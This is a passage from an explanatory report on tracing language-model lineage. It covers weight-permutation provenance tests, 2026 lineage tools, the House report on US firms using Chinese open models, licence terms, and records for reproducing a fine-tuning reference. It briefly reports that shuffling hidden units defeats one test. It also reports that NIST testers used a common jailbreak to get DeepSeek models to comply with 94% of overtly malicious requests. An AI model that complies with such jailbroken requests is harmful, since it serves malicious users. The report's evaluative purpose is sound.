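The test relies on the fact that the thousands of hidden units in a layer have no natural order. If we shuffle them and rearrange the connected weights to match, the model's outputs stay the same. So if two models started independently, unit 1 in the first should resemble unit 1 in the second no more than it resembles any other unit. Fine-tuning, by contrast, leaves each unit in its place. The test works like this:

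1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each unit in one is to each unit in the other.
2. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original numbering, and convert the result to a p-value.
4. Combine the p-values from all layers.

If a layer had only ten units, two independent models would match exactly in their numbering about once in 3.6 million tries. Real layers are far larger, so related models get extremely small p-values. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The table compares five of the models with Llama 2 7B. The last column shows how much their next-token probabilities differ from Llama 2's, on a log scale with higher numbers meaning larger differences.

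| Model | Descends from Llama 2? | p-value from weights | Difference in outputs (log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | no | 0.60 | −11.10 |
| Amber | no | 0.36 | −10.69 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.87 |
| CodeLlama 7B | yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.62 |
| Llemma 7B | yes, through CodeLlama | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.24 |

The raw difference in outputs would be misleading for CodeLlama, which was trained from Llama 2 but differs from it more than two unrelated models do. Nikolić and colleagues use a different measure and compare it with controls, but their test is most likely to miss heavily retrained models like CodeLlama.

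As long as the training method treats all hidden units alike, as standard methods do, the weight test's false-positive rate equals the threshold the tester picks. However, someone can easily defeat the test by shuffling a fine-tuned model's hidden units, which leaves its outputs unchanged and yields a p-value that gives no sign of the model's origin.

Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that makes two pairings, each from a different set of internal signals, and checks whether they agree. A shuffle should reorder both sets in the same way. This version still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch, and it can compare models of different shapes. They also used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had kept when pruning it to make Llama 3.2 3B. Unlike the first version, it has no proven false-positive rate, although its results on 141 unrelated pairs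 looked as expected.

### Tests from 2026

The newer methods use fewer resources or give more detailed results. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes from a 7-billion-parameter model instead of the full 15 gigabytes. It picked the right base for all 13 models in its main test and reported no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small. The tool found no match for SOLAR 10.7B because SOLAR's developers had added layers to an existing model.

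The tool can also estimate the weights used to merge models, if the user supplies the candidate source models. For one merge with published weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it recovered 0.37, 0.35 and 0.29. This helps explain where a merged checkpoint came from, but doesn't provide a single reference model for its log-ratio.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, also use weights. On more than 110 pairs, they could distinguish between unrelated models, different sizes from one series, and models built on the same base. For models available only through prompts, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, sort open-ended answers into a fixed set of decisions and compare the decisions. They detected 87.8% of related pairs with a false-positive rate of 1%. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a set of related models at a chosen confidence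 level rather than a single parent.

Similarity is the same in both directions, so most of these tests can't tell a parent from its child. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, infer the direction from the log-ratio, averaged per token over examples from each candidate fine-tuning task. Compared with its true parent, a model should show a large increase only on the task it was last fine-tuned on. It should show increases on two tasks compared with a grandparent, and a decrease compared with its own child.

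This method chose the right parent 74% of the time, whereas guessing would be right about 17% of the time in most of the trees. But it requires a list of all the fine-tuning tasks and a collection with no missing generations, and someone looking for an unpublished reference has neither.

### What shared descent leaves open

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool correctly traced Zephyr beta, one of the DPO models in RewardBench, to Mistral 7B v0.1. But Zephyr's developers fine-tuned Mistral on example answers before running DPO, so the reference model is the checkpoint produced by that fine-tuning. Sometimes even the base model is uncertain, because the tool can't always distinguish Mistral v0.1 from the closely related v0.3.

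The tests of Zhu and colleagues don't distinguish a parent from a sibling either. Vicuna v1.5 and CodeLlama both descend from Llama 2, so they count as related, but a log-ratio between them would compare two different fine-tuning runs. The tests are more useful for ruling models out. A proposed reference that tests as independent of the fine-tuned model is the wrong one, unless someone has disguised the weights.

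A weight test can't detect whether a model was trained on another model's outputs. For example, DeepSeek made R1-Distill-1.5B, the starting point of JustRL, by training a Qwen model on reasoning examples generated by the much larger R1. A weight test could link JustRL to Qwen, but not to R1.

No test of descent identifies the reward, either, because two developers could start from the same checkpoint and train one model to refuse more requests and the other to refuse fewer.

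### Airbnb's assistant and the House report

Companies already run large services on other developers' checkpoints. Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, Alibaba's open model family, on US servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none.

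On November 20, 2026, two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, released a report that examined Airbnb, DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen compare Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that American networks later had to remove at great expense (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*).

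The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that models are harder to trace than hardware because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. It also warns that prices and licence terms may worsen once companies depend on the models, and that Chinese developers are giving away powerful hacking abilities.

The companies use Chinese models because they are cheap, perform close to the best American ones and are easy to customise. The chairmen concede that American developers offer no open model with the same combination. They also accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Switching can be slow. DoorDash, which has deployed 25 Chinese model families, estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months.

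The measurements from Hugging Face support the chairmen's point that models are hard to trace, but the problem isn't specific to China, since a renamed Llama is as hard to trace as a renamed Qwen. Provenance tests would help a company check whether a supplier's product is a known model under another name. They wouldn't help with another of the report's complaints, that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from American models, because that is distillation.

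### Government tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published tests of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), the most secure of the three complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. In 2026, according to the House report, NIST identified a model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far.

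Like any safety score, these results don't identify the reward behind the training. They also may not hold for a company's customised version, because further training can strengthen or weaken a behaviour.

### Licence terms

Some licences restrict training other models on a checkpoint's outputs. Meta's licence for Llama 3 prohibited using outputs to improve any other large language model. The Llama 3.1 licence allows it, but a developer who distributes the resulting model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. Google's terms for Gemma 2 treat a model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly as a derivative, so its developer has to pass the terms on to users. DeepSeek explicitly allows distillation from R1.

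A developer who trains a student on a log-ratio uses probabilities from two checkpoints, and so may have to comply with two licences besides the student's own. Licences written for generated text may not make clear whether token probabilities count as outputs, so it is safer to assume that they do.

The licence on a model's page isn't always reliable. Laufer and colleagues found that licences often become looser from parent to child, for example from Gemma's terms to the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, even where this may break the parent's terms. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked about 4,100 models labelled with a permissive licence and found that 95.8% didn't include the licence text, which those licences require. Checking a model's licence therefore requires tracing its lineage back to the first model.

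### Records for reproducing a log-ratio

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) says that records of a model's origin are scattered across Hugging Face, GitHub and academic papers, and that nothing enforces their completeness. A developer who plans to use a log-ratio, or to let others use one, can avoid most of the work of tracing a model's origin by keeping the following.

| Record | What to keep | Why it matters |
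|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | The repository's version code and a hash of every file | A repository can change while its name stays the same |
| Reference | The same details for the checkpoint that the loss or KL penalty used, and a copy of its weights | The parent field may name an earlier model |
| Tokenizer | Its files, including any added tokens | A different division into tokens changes the scores |
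| Chat template | The full template and any system prompt | Both models must score the same text |
| Training description | Algorithm, β, form of the KL penalty, data, source of the reward, number of steps and any merging | Without it, nobody can tell whether the log-ratio should match the reward |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single weight changes the code. Matching hashes therefore confirm that two people have the same checkpoint, which the provenance tests aren't designed to do. But comparing hashes can't show that one model was fine-tuned from another, so a hash only helps if someone recorded the starting model's hash when the fine-tuning was done.

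The log-probabilities that both models give to a few dozen fixed responses are also worth saving. Anyone who later loads the pair can recompute them, and a difference larger than rounding error means that the weights, tokenizer, template or another part of the setup has changed.
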